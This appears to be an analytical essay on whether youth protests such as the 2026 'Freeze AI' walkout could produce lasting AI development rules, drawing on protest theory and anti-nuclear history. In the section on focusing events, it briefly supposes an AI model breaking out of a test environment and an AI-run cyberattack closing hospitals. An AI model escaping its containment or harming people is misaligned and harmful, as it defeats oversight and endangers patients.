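# Whether Youth Mass Mobilization Could Shift AI Development Policy

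## What young campaigners are asking for, and what would count as success

On 20 October 2026, students and other activists rallied in 50 US cities and college campuses for the National Walkout to Freeze AI. They wanted companies to stop developing more capable AI until the public and Congress could set rules for it, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), which covered the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that organizers expected students from MIT, Harvard and five other institutions, along with professors and workers, at the State House in Boston.

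Mass action by young people might produce binding rules on how companies build AI, which officials enforce and which outlast the politicians who passed them. Or it might only draw attention that fades before Congress settles anything. Which is more likely depends on what the campaigners want, and in the autumn of 2026 they wanted several things. One person might have come to the San Francisco rally to stop companies from building dangerous machines, and another because of data centres' effect on the water supply.

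### What each demand would stop

Companies train an advanced AI model by running a learning program over enormous amounts of text and other data, for weeks or months, on thousands of specialized chips. They later release the model in products. AI development policy means rules on building and training models, not on what schools, employers or customers do with a finished one. A government could write very strict rules on use without doing much to delay the next model.

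A pause stops the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI labs to pause for at least six months. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, later cited that request in support of a bill. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a much longer halt to the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Its proposal counts a system as more powerful if it has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, or if its developers expect it to outperform GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay legal. The leading companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so this pause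 would now stop work on every frontier model.

The condition for ending a pause matters more than the condition for starting one. PauseAI would let training resume once people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. It concedes that nobody may ever learn how, in which case the pause would be permanent.

"Freeze" is mostly another word for the same demand, and KQED's report used the two interchangeably. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) traces the term to Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and MIT doctoral student who in 1980 called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Earlier disarmament campaigns had opposed single weapons with technical arguments, and Forsberg thought a simple halt by both sides would draw far more people. Her proposal named the activities that would stop and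 the two governments that would stop them. The AI walkout borrowed its simplicity, but "Freeze AI Now" leaves open which training runs it covers, in which countries, and what would end the freeze.

A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, has a narrower target than a pause and no end date. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and treated the ban and his renewed call for a pause as separate demands. The two could still overlap, depending on which systems the ban covers. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The press release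 from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the ban covers systems that "surpass human intelligence". The difference matters because OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI on a par with people across most tasks. Under the "match or exceed" wording, the ban might well apply to a model already on the market.

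A ban on superintelligence would have to prohibit a machine that nobody has built yet. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one way to do this, in which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict research. In practice, then, a ban would need much the same inspectors as a pause. Humans in Control (2026), a grassroots group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026 and a partner in the walkout, has the similar long-term goal of a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

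Licensing lets development continue with permission. Requiring a licence before a company trains a model restricts development directly, while requiring one only before release affects it indirectly, by making an expensive model harder to sell. PauseAI wants an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes, to require both. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause advanced development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, so the pause would lead to something close to licensing. The bill therefore combines three of these demands, but a supporter of one need not support the others and could, for example, want a regulator but think a pause foolish.

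Many of the things young people ask for concern how AI is used rather than how it is developed. On the day of the walkout, Hyson (2026), in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*, reported on students at San Diego State University who wanted California's state university system to end a three-year, $39 million deal. Cancelling it would lose OpenAI a customer but would not restrict its training runs. *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here’s What It Includes* (Langreo, 2026) describes how 98 high school students from all 50 states spent three days in Boston that July drafting and voting on a national framework for AI use in schools. Some proposals in Congress also focus on AI products. Common Dreams covered the Sanders and Casar bill alongside one that two House members introduced the same day, which would have a federal standards institute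 publish voluntary guidelines for organizations that deploy AI agents.

It is harder to judge whether a data centre moratorium would count as success. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* quotes a bill that would halt the construction or upgrading of all new AI data centre projects until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Training needs data centres, so a moratorium would eventually constrain development, but companies could keep training in the buildings they already have or put up new ones abroad. Many supporters also have other reasons for wanting a moratorium. Resistbot's petition *No More Blank Checks for AI* calls on Congress to enact both the moratorium and the superintelligence ban, and it opens with electricity bills, strained water supplies and tax breaks. Such a broad coalition is easier to recruit for but also easier to split, because a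 law that made AI companies pay for their own power might satisfy many of its members without restricting training.

### Who is asking

Youth mobilization means collective political action by people under about 30. The term covers two types of campaign that are easy to confuse: youth-led campaigns, in which young people make the decisions, and youth-composed campaigns, in which most participants are young, regardless of who planned it.

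PauseAI was not designed as a youth group. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and it recruits members of any age to campaign for a treaty and a halt to AI training.

Irreplaceable, the nonprofit behind the October walkout, is an adult organization that turned to students. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in August 2026. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, co-founded the climate group 350.org and has run climate and democracy campaigns for two decades, according to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026). Irreplaceable claims to speak for "everyday Americans" and wants "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". Only the slowdown, which it defines as preventing AI systems that pose existential risks, is clearly about AI development.

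The walkout leaned young. Of 22 sites on a partial list that the organizers posted in advance on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, 19 were universities. The partners included Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow and the Campus Climate Network, but also National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen. The campaign is best described as adult-led, with a day of action made up largely of young people, though with exceptions in some cities. Even the label "youth group" can be loose. The Sunrise Movement, a climate organization that was also a partner, had no age limit when Fortune's *Sara Blazevic and Varshini Prakash* profiled its founders, and anyone who identified as young could join.

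Encode comes closest to the youth-led type. Sneha Revanur founded it at 15, about six years before the interview by Qureshi (2026), as a network of unpaid students. The volunteers had energy, but Encode struggled to turn it into results, so it began to assemble people who already had a stake in AI policy, among them conservative family advocates, mothers who had lost children, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. It now works for state laws on advanced AI and against attempts in Congress to override them. Revanur is still in her early twenties, so Encode remains youth-led in a sense, but its coalition is not made up of young people. Encode, the best-known youth organization in AI policy, got its laws after it stopped relying on student volunteers. This does not show that mass youth mobilization is ineffective, since Encode never had a mass movement.

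Many members of a youth campaign cannot vote, so they have to work through people who can, or through politicians who expect to face them later. This applies much more to school pupils than to the college students of October 2026, most of whom were old enough to vote in the congressional elections two weeks later. Young people will also live longest with AI's effects on work, politics and safety, which gives them a claim that retired campaigners cannot make. Students usually lose less by missing a lecture than nurses do by missing a shift, so a student crowd is easier to raise, and perhaps easier for a legislator to dismiss. A college class leaves after four years, so to last, a student campaign has to keep replacing its members or, like Encode, grow into something else.

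### A ladder of outcomes

"Success" can mean almost anything in this field, so it helps to set the possible results in order, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. People take part: they march, walk out, sign or join.
2. The media and voters notice.
3. The issue reaches the political agenda, so that legislators write bills and hold hearings and candidates have to take a position.
4. A law passes.
5. Officials enforce the law, and a company that breaks it pays a price.
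6. The law survives at least one change of government or a serious attempt at repeal.

Lasting regulation means a binding rule that has reached the sixth rung. Campaigns do not always climb the rungs in order. A disaster can put an issue on the agenda before anyone marches, and a few skilled lobbyists can get a law passed with very little public turnout.

Most claims of success concern the first three rungs because organizers can count sites and signatures within a day and need good news to keep supporters. Enforcement and survival take years and have many causes besides the protest. But outsiders can learn little from the early numbers, even about participation. Fifty cities and campuses is far fewer than the more than 200 campuses involved in a student walkout against sexual violence twelve days earlier, which was reported in the Daily Bruin's *Hundreds of UCLA students participate in national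 walkout against sexual violence* (2026).

Some claims go straight from turnout to policy change. On its walkout page, Irreplaceable recalls the million people who filled Central Park for a nuclear freeze in June 1982 and adds that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." Both things happened, but the page offers no evidence on whether the crowd caused the retreat.

A new law needs the same scrutiny. Revanur is proud of the state laws that Encode helped pass, but grants that their immediate effect is modest, because many companies were already writing the safety plans that the laws require. Revanur thinks the real gain is that capable states are learning to regulate AI and could act quickly if the federal government does not. That may prove right, but it depends on future enforcement, so nobody can judge it yet.

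Campaigners tend to plan only as far as getting rules passed, and Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* is an example. The group means to build a base in 2026, gather a coalition in 2027, make AI an unavoidable issue in the 2028 election, and push a new president and Congress to legislate in 2029. It wants binding rules "on the books" by 1 January 2030, but the plan has no step for enforcing or defending them. If everything went to schedule, a newly elected Congress could first try to repeal the law in January 2031. The successor to the president who signed it would ordinarily take office no earlier than January 2033, when a student who walked out at 20 would be 26.

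A pause fits the top of the ladder badly, because its supporters usually mean it to end. For a pause campaign, the lasting result has to be whatever the pause was meant to allow time for, such as a working regulator. If the pause lifts once that regulator is in place, it has succeeded. If it lapses because a new government has lost interest, with no regulator to take over, it has failed, even if it held for two years.

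## Theories of how protest becomes law and why attention fades

A government that lets a pause lapse may be following its voters, who lost interest first. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that voters nearly always lose interest. His essay, reproduced at length in Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), describes what is now usually called the attention cycle, in which the public suddenly takes up a problem, worries about it briefly, and drops it while it is still largely unsolved. Downs thought this had little to do with whether the problem was getting better or worse.

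The cycle has five stages. In the first, some experts and interest groups are alarmed, but hardly anyone else is. In the second, a dramatic event alarms everybody, and people become confident that the country can fix the problem quickly if it tries. In the third, people learn how much a fix would cost and that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Smog, for example, comes largely from cars that people like to drive. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some put the subject out of their minds because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By then, a newer problem has usually reached its own second stage. In the fifth, the old problem gets only occasional attention, but most of the agencies and programmes that the government set up when interest was high remain.

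Downs expected only some problems to go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and no longer be exciting. Advanced AI easily meets the second condition. It does not yet meet the third, because companies keep releasing models that make news. Whether it meets the first depends a lot on what AI does to jobs. Thingfinder notes that in Gallup's polling on the country's most important problem, the economy is a perennial concern while most other issues come and go. If enough people come to see AI as an economic problem, they may tire of it more slowly than they would of a warning about the future.

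It matters a great deal to a campaign whether a law passes before the public reaches the third stage, when people learn the cost. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs never made clear whether this happens before or after the government acts. If people learn the cost first, interest may fade and leave nothing behind, but once the government has acted, there is an agency with a budget, a staff and people who rely on it, and it will not close just because the public loses interest.

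Peters and Hogwood tested this using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. This activity had a clear peak decade in nearly every policy area. It then fell, but on average remained 66% higher than before the peak. Activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of 12 areas, and a decade later in four more.

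The 66% figure is weaker than it looks. It rests on five policy areas, and the paper's table shows that one of them, education, was busiest in the 1970s, the last decade in the data, so activity after the peak can't be measured. Housing, which is not among the five, peaked in the 1940s, and its average activity in later decades was about the same as in the 1930s. Later events also weakened Downs's example of an institution that outlived public interest, the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the War on Poverty in the 1960s. Congress replaced it within three years of the essay and abolished its successor in 1981, although Head Start, a preschool programme that the office had launched, is still running.

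Conflict may slow the decline in attention. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who observed that journalists find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus. For a pause campaign, a fight between the parties would help keep AI in the news but also make a law harder to pass.

### Getting from attention to a bill

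In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some problems reach the government's agenda while others that are just as serious do not. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe his explanation as three more or less independent streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work up proposals. The politics stream contains elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Occasionally a policy window opens, and for a short time someone can join all three. That person is often what Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, who has been promoting a solution for years and now has a problem to attach it to.

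A policy solution has to be ready by the time a problem gets attention, or very soon after. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, and that most windows close unused. Protest acts mainly on the problem and politics streams. It can make officials see AI as a problem they must address and change their reading of the public mood, but a crowd cannot draft a workable definition of a prohibited training run, so someone else must have the text ready. Sanders and Casar have a bill, but opponents would attack the uncertainty over which systems it bans as soon as a window opened.

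Kingdon mostly explained how issues get onto the agenda, which is only the third rung on the ladder of outcomes. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later attempts to extend his theory to the passing of laws. One of them, by Herweg and colleagues, has two windows. The first produces a proposal. In the second, the proposal becomes law or fails, depending on who holds a veto and how many seats each party has. A march can help open the first window, but it has much less effect on the second unless it also changes who wins elections.

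Signé also describes a 2024 study in which Schiff examined whether public attention to AI on social media drew the attention of Congress. It did, but only when people discussed AI's economic side. Policymakers did not follow public discussion of ethics, even though their own attention to ethics was growing. This is indirect evidence about a pause, because fear of superintelligence is not quite the same as concern about ethics. Together with the Gallup pattern, though, it suggests that worry about jobs probably lasts longer, and has more influence in Congress, than worry about catastrophe. But a Congress worried about jobs could pay for retraining or tax automation and leave AI development alone.

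Kingdon's theory is perhaps too easy to apply. Google Scholar lists more than 30,000 citations of the book, and DeLeo and colleagues report complaints that researchers use its terms without agreeing on their definitions. If a bill fails, anyone can say afterwards that the window was shut. Cairney and Zahariadis tried to make the theory testable by listing conditions that should raise a proposal's chances. In Signé's summary, these include technical feasibility, an acceptable cost, a governing party that "owns" the issue, and limited organized opposition. A pause does badly on the last condition because its opponents include some of the richest companies in the world. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues, who call such companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote problems, solutions and politicians simultaneously and do not have to wait for a window.

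Disasters are the best-known way for a window to open. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as a disaster or a shooting, that puts a problem on the political agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that they led to quite different politics. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 had less concrete results. Birkland attributes the difference to the accident's intangible effects and to an already highly polarized debate on nuclear power. An event also has more effect when its cause and harm are clear and organized groups are ready to use it.

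People don't need an expert to see the harm when an oil spill kills seabirds. An AI model that broke out of a test environment would probably be more like Three Mile Island, with specialists arguing for months about how close it had come to doing harm. An AI-run cyberattack that closed hospitals would be more like the *Exxon Valdez*, though even then some people would blame the hospitals' old software. If Birkland is right, a youth campaign may do its most useful work before such an event, by building groups that can act in the weeks after it. This would be a smaller role than campaigners usually claim for a mass movement, and they couldn't control when the event happened.

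### What a crowd tells a politician

Most protests do not follow a disaster, but organizers still expect officials to take notice. *Social Movements, 1768-2004* (Tilly, 2004) lists four things that protesters try to display: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Neat clothes and clergy in the crowd suggest worthiness, matching banners and chants show unity, and full streets and long petitions show numbers. People show commitment by turning out in bad weather, resisting repression or making an obvious sacrifice. Tilly, a historian and sociologist, reserved the term "social movement" for sustained campaigns, so a single day of walkouts would not qualify.

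Tilly's list describes what movements do without proving that any of it works. Wouters and Walgrave (2015) turned it into a theory of persuasion. They argue that because most citizens see protests only through the mass media, a protest's persuasiveness depends on how worthy, united, numerous and committed the protesters look in the coverage. The October walkout was probably weakest on unity, because its supporters wanted such different things, and on commitment, because missing a lecture is a small sacrifice.

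The political scientist Susanne Lohmann's model in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) shows most clearly why sacrifice might matter. It treats protest as information for a political leader who does not know what citizens know about a policy. Marching takes time and effort, and one more marcher hardly changes the outcome, so each person has a reason to stay home and let others march. When many people march anyway, the leader learns something about what they know.

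The leader learns more from some marchers than from others. Extremists march regardless of what they privately know, because they want to push the leader their way. Moderates who barely care stay at home, so the informative marchers are the moderates who care enough to take the trouble to march. A sensible leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes policy only if the remainder passes some threshold. Suppose that 50,000 people march against AI, and an official estimates that 40,000 of them would march against any large company. The official learns from the other 10,000, so a march of 30,000 that included 15,000 people like them would carry more weight.

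The same idea works with probabilities. The numbers in this example are invented. An official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will decide votes at the next election. If it will, the official would expect to see a large, costly protest with probability 0.6. If it will not, such a protest might still happen, with probability 0.1. One does happen. To update the belief, the official takes the chance that AI decides votes and the protest happens, and divides it by the total chance that the protest happens:

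(0.10 × 0.6) ÷ (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%

Now suppose that the campaign had organized something cheap, such as an online petition. The official would expect to see a big petition with probability 0.9 if AI decides votes and 0.6 if it does not:

(0.10 × 0.9) ÷ (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.6) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 14%

The petition might have ten times as many names as the march had marchers, but it hardly changes the official's mind because it would probably have appeared even if AI were not an issue that decides votes. The petition is only one and a half times as likely if AI is such an issue as if it is not, while the march is six times as likely. The march is a costly signal, an action that shows commitment because people who cared little would not take the trouble.

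A failed protest also informs the official. If the organizers call for a large, demanding protest and few people come, the official's belief falls from 10% to a little under 5%, so calling a national walkout is risky.

The calculation changes for students because marching is easier for them than for most people. Suppose the official thinks students turn out for almost any cause, and so puts the probability of a large student march at 0.3 even if AI decides no votes. The protest then raises the official's belief to only 18%. A student campaign could recover some of the difference by doing something harder, such as turning out again during exams or bringing people who can't easily take a day off. A second identical march by the same students would add much less than the first, because the official already knows they will march.

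Officials also learn from whether a protest's opponents act. In Lohmann's (1995) *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, people act for or against the status quo or abstain, and the policymaker draws conclusions from all three. Few people are likely to march in favour of faster AI development. An official could take their absence as a sign that nobody minds a pause, or could remember that the companies have lobbyists and do not need to march.

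The model leaves out a lot. An official who puts the probability at 40% might still not act, and even one who was certain that people voted on the issue of AI could respond with only a speech. The model also assumes that officials draw these inferences carefully, which studies of protest and votes can check.

### Why 3.5% is the wrong target

Many activists hope that a large enough protest would change policy by itself, and they often cite the "3.5% rule", which holds that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5% of its population. In the United States, that is about 11 million people.

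The number comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist now at Harvard. According to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth initially believed that only violence had brought about major political change, and took up a challenge at a workshop to prove it. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan then spent two years collecting cases. According to the Commons Library, their data covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. A campaign counted as a success if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the result. Nonviolent campaigns were twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that none had failed after 3.5% of the population took part in a single peak event.

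Chenoweth has since heavily qualified the rule in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), which calls the figure a description of past movements and not necessarily a prescription for new ones. Even for revolutions, reaching the threshold isn't sufficient, since the movement in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed with more than 6% of the population taking part at its peak. It isn't necessary either, since most of the mass nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5%.

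It transfers badly to a demand for a law in a democracy, mainly because mass participation would have to work in a different way. In a revolution, mass participation can bring down a government by disrupting the economy and persuading officials, soldiers and police to stop obeying. But a senator who opposes a pause can ignore 11 million marchers, most of whom live in other states, and win re-election with the votes of people who didn't march. The measure of success, whether a campaign got what it wanted within a year of its peak, is also a fair test for the fall of a dictator but not for lasting regulation, which has to survive a change of government.

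The sociologist David S. Meyer further objects in *The 3.5% fallacy* (Politics Outdoors, 2025) that a crowd of that size can only gather under certain conditions, such as tolerant or incompetent policing, broad public support and help from major institutions, and that those conditions might produce a victory on their own. The crowd would then be partly a result of a movement already winning. Chenoweth adds that the campaigns in the data took place before anybody had heard of the rule, so no one knows whether it holds for campaigns that deliberately aim for the threshold. A campaign could bus in enough marchers to reach it without building the organization that earlier movements needed.

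Meyer still thinks turnout matters, because it shows where citizens stand and how strongly they feel. But the 3.5% figure gives no estimate of how many people a campaign to regulate AI would need.

### Friends in office, and laws that last

The sociologist Edwin Amenta argues that protest rarely forces officials to do anything. In *When Movements Matter* (2006), he studied the Townsend Plan, a 1930s movement that demanded a government pension of $200 a month for every American over 60. The movement organized some two million older people into local clubs but never won that pension. Amenta still credits it with much of the political push behind old-age benefits in their early years.

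A movement gets results when people already in government see it as helping or threatening something they want, such as a seat, a programme or a larger budget for their agency. Modest protest may be enough when sympathetic officials hold power, because it gives them a reason to do what they already favour. Against hostile officials, the movement has to try something stronger, usually defeating them at elections. Scholars call a political system's openness to a movement's demands "political opportunity", and Herbert Kitschelt used a similar idea to compare anti-nuclear movements in four countries.

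Amenta and Lohmann can both be right, but their theories imply different advice. In Lohmann's model, the campaign should concentrate on making its protest larger, less predictable and more demanding for participants. Amenta would have it first find out who chairs the relevant committee. A campaign with a fixed budget would have to choose between another national walkout and, say, organizing in a dozen districts where the incumbent might be persuaded or beaten.

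Passing the law is only the fourth rung. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happened to major American reforms after they became law. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later closed the agency that had set their routes and fares. New airlines started up, old ones rebuilt their networks, and soon hardly anyone with money in the industry wanted the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but it left Congress free to write new loopholes and gave no organized group much reason to defend a clean tax code, so the loopholes gradually returned. Both laws had passed with bipartisan support. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it breaks up the arrangements that protected the old policy and leads people to invest in the new one.

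A law has lock-in when its features make it hard to undo, and a bare pause on AI development would have very little. Its benefits, if it worked, would be spread thinly over everyone, and people seldom lobby to keep a law because it may have prevented a disaster. The AI companies would keep their chips, engineers and lobbyists, and every month of the pause would give them more reason to end it. A licensing agency would have more lock-in because it would create work for inspectors, testing firms and insurers, whose income would then depend on the rules. Even some licensed companies might defend the agency because it would keep out cheaper rivals, although an agency that relies on such support may end up serving its supporters' interests.

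### Why students can march, and why they leave

All of this takes years, which is a particular problem for the young. The sociologist Doug McAdam used the term "biographical availability" for freedom from commitments that make activism harder, such as a full-time job, a marriage or children. College students have unusually few of these commitments. They also live close together and can skip a day of classes.

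People who are free to take part in a protest may still stay away. In 1964 civil rights groups recruited volunteers, most of them white college students from the North, to register Black voters in Mississippi that summer, where some of them risked being killed. McAdam later compared the applicants who went with those who were accepted and then withdrew. The two groups held similar beliefs, but those who went had stronger ties to other volunteers, belonged to more political organizations and had more experience of activism. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter, also attributes joining to people's beliefs, life events and place in social networks. Most students who worry about AI will therefore not march unless a friend asks them to.

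The freedom is also temporary. A hypothetical campus group of 40 members, spread evenly over a four-year degree, loses ten to graduation each year. If one in five of the rest drops out from boredom, frustration or fear, another six leave, and the group must recruit 16 new members a year to stay the same size. It also loses the people who know which legislators' aides will take their calls. By January 2030, Irreplaceable's target date for binding rules, only students who were in their first year at the time of the walkout would normally still be in college.

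Students who leave a group may stay politically active. When McAdam traced applicants to the Mississippi Freedom Summer project about twenty years later, those who had gone were still more politically active than those who had withdrawn. But that summer was far more intense than an afternoon's walkout, and former activists scattered across the country do not form an organization. An organization needs people to keep its membership lists, and in practice they are usually paid adults.

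### What the histories can test

Almost any of these theories can explain a single success after the fact. They are easier to tell apart in cases where one factor was present and another was missing.

If Downs is right about timing, laws should pass within a year or two of the peak in attention, or not until attention peaks again. If officials respond to the information a protest gives them, protests that are larger or demand more of participants should bring more change whichever party governs. Amenta's theory predicts that the same protest will produce laws where officials were already sympathetic and very little elsewhere. American states are a good place to compare the last two theories, because a national march or a shooting draws attention in all 50 at about the same time.

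Birkland's work suggests that new rules should follow accidents more closely than marches, and that an accident with visible victims should have more effect on rules than one whose harm people can't see for themselves. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons had both kinds of accident, as well as some of the largest demonstrations of the twentieth century.

Patashnik's account implies that a law can survive the collapse of the movement behind it if it has an agency to administer it and groups with a stake in defending it. Without that support, it may not last even if the protests continue. If turnover is as damaging as McAdam's work implies, youth-led campaigns should shrink around the time their founders graduate, unless an older organization takes over the work.

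## The anti-nuclear movements: test bans, the Freeze and reactor closures

The campaign against nuclear testing got a binding treaty in about six years, although the treaty banned less than campaigners had asked for. The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s was much larger but never achieved a freeze. West Germany's movement against nuclear power took 27 years to get a national phase-out law. A later government weakened that law, but the movement secured a new phase-out within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan.

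Young people marched in all of these campaigns but did not lead any of them. There are few reliable figures on the marchers' ages, so the best guide to how large a part young people played is who founded and ran the main groups.

### Baby teeth and the test ban

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Over the next few years, people far from any test site learned that they were taking in fallout too. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, behaves much like calcium, so it travels from grass to cows to milk and settles in children's bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. They eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. Their first results, published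 in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen through the 1950s. Children born around 1963 had dozens of times as much as those born before large-scale testing.

The main American campaign group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, which the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found in 1957. *Looking Back*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes its first newspaper advertisement, in which 48 prominent Americans called on all countries to stop nuclear tests immediately. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began the following year and wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Many students and teenagers joined its Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, but its first president, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, was 85.

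American students founded the Student Peace Union in 1959. In February 1962 several thousand students picketed the White House, and President Kennedy sent them coffee. Women Strike for Peace drew more on their mothers' generation. In November 1961 perhaps 50,000 women, many of them worried about radioactive fallout in milk, left their homes and jobs for a day. The next year the group sent delegates, including Coretta Scott King, to disarmament talks in Geneva, according to HuffPost. The movement therefore had a youth-led wing, but adults ran the organizations that governments listened to.

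In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. An American diplomat interviewed in ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) remembered pressure that year to stop at least the tests in the atmosphere, and big demonstrations, especially in England. But no treaty required the pause, and the Soviet Union began testing again at the end of August 1961. The other two quickly followed.

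The talks kept failing over inspections. Seismometers abroad could detect underground explosions but not always distinguish small ones from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect sites in person. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had persuaded colleagues to accept two or three inspections a year, believing Kennedy would settle for that. Kennedy asked for more, and Khrushchev felt betrayed. Years later Randall Forsberg, then a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, learned that the Americans had held out for seven inspections and the Soviets for three, and wondered why they had not compromised on five.

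Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and spent six hours with Khrushchev in April 1963 trying to repair the damage. He also pressed Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech and wrote a draft of it. Kennedy gave the speech in June, and within seven weeks negotiators in Moscow had a treaty. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests. Monitors outside a country can detect explosions in the air, under water or in space, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Cousins ran a citizens' committee to win over the Senate, and debated one of the treaty's opponents, the physicist Edward Teller, on television. The Senate approved the treaty that September, 80 to 19.

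The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963, about six years after SANE's advertisement. It has outlasted every government that signed it, which puts it on the top rung of the ladder of outcomes. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

Cousins had hoped that the ban would begin a process of disarmament, but it did not. The sociologist David Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that the number of nuclear tests rose after 1963, because the nuclear powers moved them underground. With the fallout gone, most people stopped worrying about tests. Wittner adds in Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* that some activists were exhausted and others moved on to opposing the Vietnam War. The Student Peace Union closed in 1964. Governments did not agree on a treaty against all testing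 until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never come into force.

### A million people for a freeze

By 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Forsberg persuaded them to call for both countries to stop. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes the plan that Forsberg and a fellow activist drew up for 1980 to 1984. They would sign up the peace groups, win over major interest groups, educate Middle America, and only then take the issue into elections. Without waiting for the earlier steps, volunteers in western Massachusetts put a freeze proposal on the local ballot in November 1980, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* adds that it won in 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day.

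Young people clearly did not lead the Freeze, and its endorsements suggest that they did not make up most of its supporters either. The organizers wanted to look respectable, so they turned down office space on the East Coast and set up their headquarters in St Louis. Forsberg was 36 when the campaign published its call, and its first coordinator, Randy Kehler, was about the same age. Churches, unions, nurses and city councils gave it much of its influence. Students joined too, including the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who organized as an undergraduate and later studied whether the movement had worked. Children appeared in the debate mostly as people to protect, and psychologists studied their fear of nuclear war.

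Support for the freeze grew very fast. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it. The huge New York rally followed in June, and in the autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Those votes, together with ballots in Washington, DC, and 37 cities and counties, covered about a third of the American electorate. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72% of Americans in favour. The California vote was closer, at 52% to 48%. Maar reports that the California campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and that some activists thought the money should have gone to local groups that could keep pressing members of Congress after the vote.

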